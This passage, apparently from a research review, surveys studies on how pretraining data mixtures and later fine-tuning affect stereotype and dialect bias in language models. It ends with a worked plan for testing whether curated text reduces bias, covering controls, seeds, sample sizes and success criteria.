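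After fine-tuning, larger models made fewer false positives and treated the groups more evenly, whatever text they had been pretrained on. Sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" remained exceptions at every model size and with all three kinds of pretraining text.

There was only one model per size and mixture, so nobody knows how much of the pattern would hold with a different random seed. The training data for the combined models was also half Wikipedia, which is far more than most developers would use. Ali and colleagues suggest that mixing in a moderated source might reduce bias, but they leave a full test to later work.

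### Newer experiments that change the training text

The nearest recent equivalent is *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026), which uses 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences written for the paper. The sentences in each pair differ in one word or phrase, such as whether they call Sundanese people friendly or cold. One fits a common Indonesian stereotype and the other contradicts it. As in the StarCoder tests, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence.

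They trained BERT-style models from scratch for 500,000 steps on different mixtures. The score was 58.5% with Common Crawl text, 55.5% with Wikipedia and 54.6% with news articles. This is the order one would expect if curated text reduces bias, but the gaps are small. When two models answer the same n pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((d − δ²) / n)

where d is the share of pairs on which they disagree and δ is the difference. If the models disagreed on a fifth of the 544 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points. The 3.9-point gap between web text and news would then only just be statistically significant, and the 3.0-point gap between web text and Wikipedia would not be. The researchers appear to have trained only one model per mixture, so luck in training adds further uncertainty.

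Adding languages did not reduce bias either. When Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia text replaced a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text, the score rose in every language tested. The results for web text were similar, except that the mixture with the most Javanese and Sundanese text (40%) ended with a lower score in Indonesian. Better coverage of a language can evidently come with more of the stereotypes people express in it.

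*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) also reports a disappointing result, from a comparison of Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on Basque. Basque has no grammatical gender, so the researchers expected Latxa to recommend occupations in a less gendered way. Instead, Llama 2's recommendations were more balanced, with bias scores up to four times lower when the prompt was set in the United States. The test used only English prompts for Latxa, so it didn't measure what the model would recommend in Basque.

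Changing each language's share of the training data has worked better for narrowing gaps in ability between languages. In the UniMax experiments, cutting the share of English improved the model's performance in Bengali with little loss in English.

Strongly slanted text can clearly shift a model's political leanings. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' leanings generally moved towards those of the added text. Classifiers built from these models differed in how well they detected hate speech against different groups and misinformation from different outlets. This experiment and Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state news are stronger evidence of cause than the correlation Ceron and colleagues found between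 stances in corpora and models, but both added one-sided text.

The effect of books may depend on the model. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on books, Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam less often, while Google's Gemini mentioned both more often. De la Rosa and colleagues also found inconsistent fairness scores for Norwegian models.

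*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) has the best recent controls, though it edited a corpus instead of mixing in another one. The study trained small BERT-style models on a corpus of about 100 million words. One experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The control added the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both versions slowed the model's learning, but only the gender-balanced one clearly reduced bias. Results were similar across four seeds.

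Another experiment removed all toxic sentences, about 3% of the corpus. This reduced bias significantly, but removing the same number of harmless sentences did not. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text carried that model's own biases. A developer with a biased web corpus may therefore reduce bias more by making a targeted edit than by adding many books.

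Each of these runs took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for the original BERT. Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether the small models respond to bias-reduction methods as BERT does, and found a correlation of 0.98 for the one that needed the least compute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only about eight methods and because canonical correlation, the statistic they used, combines the measures in whatever way gives the highest correlation. They recommend using small models to find promising methods and then confirming those methods on larger models.

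### Whether the change lasts through later training

Even a real reduction in base-model bias may not last through post-training. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias about occupations from the corpus to the finished model. They counted male and female words near 220 occupations in Dolma, the corpus for an early version of Olmo. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then collected over three million responses about the same occupations from the base model and two post-trained versions.

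The table shows the average distance from an even split between male and female. A distance of 25 points means, for example, 75% male and 25% female.

| Text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 points |
| Base model | 35 points |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 21 points |
| After preference training as well | 25 points |

The base model reproduced the gender bias in its data and seems to have exaggerated it. Some of the increase may come from how the researchers counted responses, because they discarded any that contained both male and female words. The final model has the same score as Dolma but leans the other way, mentioning women more often than men in most occupations. Later training can therefore reverse a bias in the overall numbers, although occupations such as construction remained comparatively male. The study used one corpus, so it doesn't show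 how a different mixture would change the result.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) directly tested whether the effects of changing a model before fine-tuning persist afterward. They altered the pretrained model RoBERTa in several ways, such as adding random noise to its weights or using an algorithm to remove gender associations. They then fine-tuned each version to identify people's occupations from online biographies or to detect toxic comments.

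The changes before fine-tuning made little difference to the bias. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she", however strongly the researchers had reduced the gender associations. Even models with no pretraining showed nearly the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. The make-up of the fine-tuning data predicted the bias better. A 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct answers for women to those for men.

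But pretraining still mattered when the fine-tuning data contained no relevant examples. After Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, the pretrained model still treated the word "gay" on its own as toxic, while a model without pretraining did not. Balancing the pronouns in the biographies didn't reduce the pretrained model's bias either.

Other studies found that more of the bias, or of its reduction, carries over. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a first round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias could help in later tasks. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023) traces false statements in news summaries to assumptions about people's nationalities based on their names. Changing the fine-tuning data reduced the number of false statements but not the kinds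 of bias in them.

Dialect bias is especially persistent. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They then measured which personality traits and jobs it considered likely for each speaker. For a trait t, the score is

q(t) = average of log(p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English))

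A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. This kind of bias is *covert* because the prompt never mentions race.

Three methods of preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer, left the overall pattern in place. So did preference training on text translated into African American English. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 example answers, the trait scores changed even less, by an average of 0.05 instead of 0.18. Attitudes towards explicitly named racial groups were easier to change.

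The model's covert associations with African American English included both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, while those with standard English were neutral. The model also associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, but this result was clearest when the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, so their topics may have contributed.

The results of Steed and colleagues and of Barnhart and colleagues are compatible if later training mainly changes the associations that its data covers. A classifier trained on thousands of biographies learns about gender and occupation from them, but ordinary preference data contains little that would change what a model associates with a dialect. If this explanation is right, the pretraining mixture matters most for groups and situations that the later data leaves out, which probably include many small languages.

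People also adapt models with instructions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) found that a model's gender bias by occupation was almost the same with and without such instructions (correlations of at least 0.94). Despite the title, the models they used were already instruction-tuned, so the result shows that prompting doesn't remove bias, but not that pretraining caused it.

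The correlation can also stay high when bias falls. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias fell from 36.9% to 27.8% when the researchers presented the task as a multiple-choice question, but the correlation stayed high because the occupations with the most bias before still had the most afterwards.

### Why measures of bias disagree

A model can get a low bias score because it doesn't understand the test. On the Indonesian sentence pairs, Olmo 3's base model scores 52.4% when the published category scores are weighted by number of pairs. No other text-writing model in the study scores closer to 50%. But the Olmo team kept only English web pages, so the model may have been trained on too little Indonesian text to learn the stereotypes. Sailor2, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scores 69.5%, compared with 62.0% for the model it was built from.

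More capable models tend to score as more biased in English. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between ability and bias across 16 standard models, and 0.83 across nine small ones. A mixture could therefore lower a model's bias score simply by making the model worse at language. To detect this, every bias test should be paired with an ability test in the same language.

A score of 50% doesn't prove fairness, even in a capable model. A model scores 50% if it gives the stereotype a much higher probability in half of the pairs and a much lower one in the other half. The score doesn't measure the size of these differences, and it may partly reflect that one of the two words is more common. The pronoun gap corrects for how common the words are, but covers only gender and occupation.

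The sentence pairs also leave out communities that most Indonesians know little about, because Hanif and colleagues kept a pair only if at least three of five people recognised the stereotype. They therefore added a second test, in which models choose between a positive and a negative description for each of 336 groups and institutions. One model described the Korowai of Papua as worse off than the Javanese. Here too, the right answer is hard to know, since some groups really are poorer than others and some institutions really are more corrupt.

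Sentiment scores have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues' Common Crawl models completed sentences about identity groups with words like "stupid" and "insane", while the Wikipedia models used "injured" and "wounded". A sentiment classifier counts all four words as negative, but only "stupid" and "insane" are insults. A model trained on many reports of attacks on a minority could get a bad score for repeating them.

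Stance questionnaires measure the opinions a model expresses, which can differ from how it treats people. A model can rank migrants' job applications fairly or unfairly whether it supports or opposes strict limits on migration.

Averaging these measures into one number could hide a rise in one behind a fall in another, so it is better to choose one main measure that fits the intended use and report the others separately. For a chatbot, the main measure might be how it describes different groups, while for a program that sorts job applications it should be the gap in error rates.

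### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer has a large English web corpus and a billion tokens of recent nonfiction and encyclopedia text, and wants to know whether adding the curated text would make a model less biased. The developer compares four mixtures, or *arms*, by training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each.

| Arm | New web text | Repeated text | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|---|
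| Web only | 20 billion tokens | none | starting point |
| Repeated web | 16 billion | 1 billion tokens of random web text, four passes | control for repetition |
| Curated | 16 billion | 1 billion tokens of curated text, four passes | the mixture under test |
| More curated | 12 billion | 2 billion tokens of curated text, four passes | shows whether a larger share has a larger effect |

The main comparison is between the second and third arms, which contain the same 16 billion tokens of new web text and the same amount of repetition. Any consistent difference must come from the curated text or from the web text it replaced. The fourth arm requires another billion tokens of similar curated text, so the developer can wait to run it until the third arm shows an effect. To test books or code separately, the developer would add an arm for each.

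Before training, the developer should check that the curated text is less stereotyped than the web text. A good start would be to count pronouns near occupations and negative sentences about each group, as Ali and colleagues did. If the two sources are equally stereotyped, there is little reason to expect the mixture to reduce the model's bias.

**Seeds.** If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the smallest change worth detecting is δ, the number of runs needed per arm is about

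15.7 · σ² / δ²

With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 3 points, each arm needs about four seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level. A correction for small samples raises this to six. The developer can estimate σ from the first few control runs. Each run takes roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 83 hours on one GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Six seeds in all four arms would take about 2,000 GPU-hours.

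More seeds can't make up for too few sentence pairs. If models from different arms give different results on a fifth of the pairs, detecting a change of 3 points requires 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,700 pairs. The 544 pairs in the Indonesian test would not be enough. The developer should also report each group separately, with enough pairs for every group the mixture is supposed to help.

Stereotype pairs could be the main measure for the base models, with pronoun gaps, negative sentiment by group, and the dialect test as secondary measures. The developer then gives every model the same instruction and preference training and repeats all four tests. If the model will be used as a classifier, the developer also fine-tunes it for that task and compares false positives and missed cases by group.

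The developer should decide what will count as success before seeing any results. Four tests at the 5% level have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent, so choosing the best-looking measure afterwards would be misleading. One reasonable rule is to call the result a reduction only if it meets these conditions:

1. The main score moves at least 3 points closer to 50% than in the repeated-web arm, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.
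2. No secondary measure, and no group, gets worse by more than a limit set in advance. The confidence interval has to rule this out, because a test with little data may simply fail to notice the harm.
3. The model predicts ordinary text and answers comprehension questions about as well as the control does.

Suppose the control averages 62.0% and the curated arm 58.5%. With six seeds per arm and σ = 1.5, the confidence interval for the change runs from about −5.4 to −1.6 points, which meets the first condition. If the pronoun gap has grown beyond its limit, however, the developer should report fewer stereotypes in the sentence pairs and more gender bias about occupations, rather than claim that the model is less biased.

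If the curated arm averages 61.5% instead, the interval runs from about −2.4 to +1.4. This null result is useful because it makes a 3-point reduction unlikely. An interval from −5 to +4 would also include zero, but would mean only that the test was too small.

If a mixture reduces bias, the developer has to test it again at a larger model size, because the pronoun gap in Ali and colleagues' models grew with size on some text and shrank on other text. The developer also has to compare the arms again after post-training. If the difference has disappeared by then, the mixture has made the base model less biased but not the assistant.
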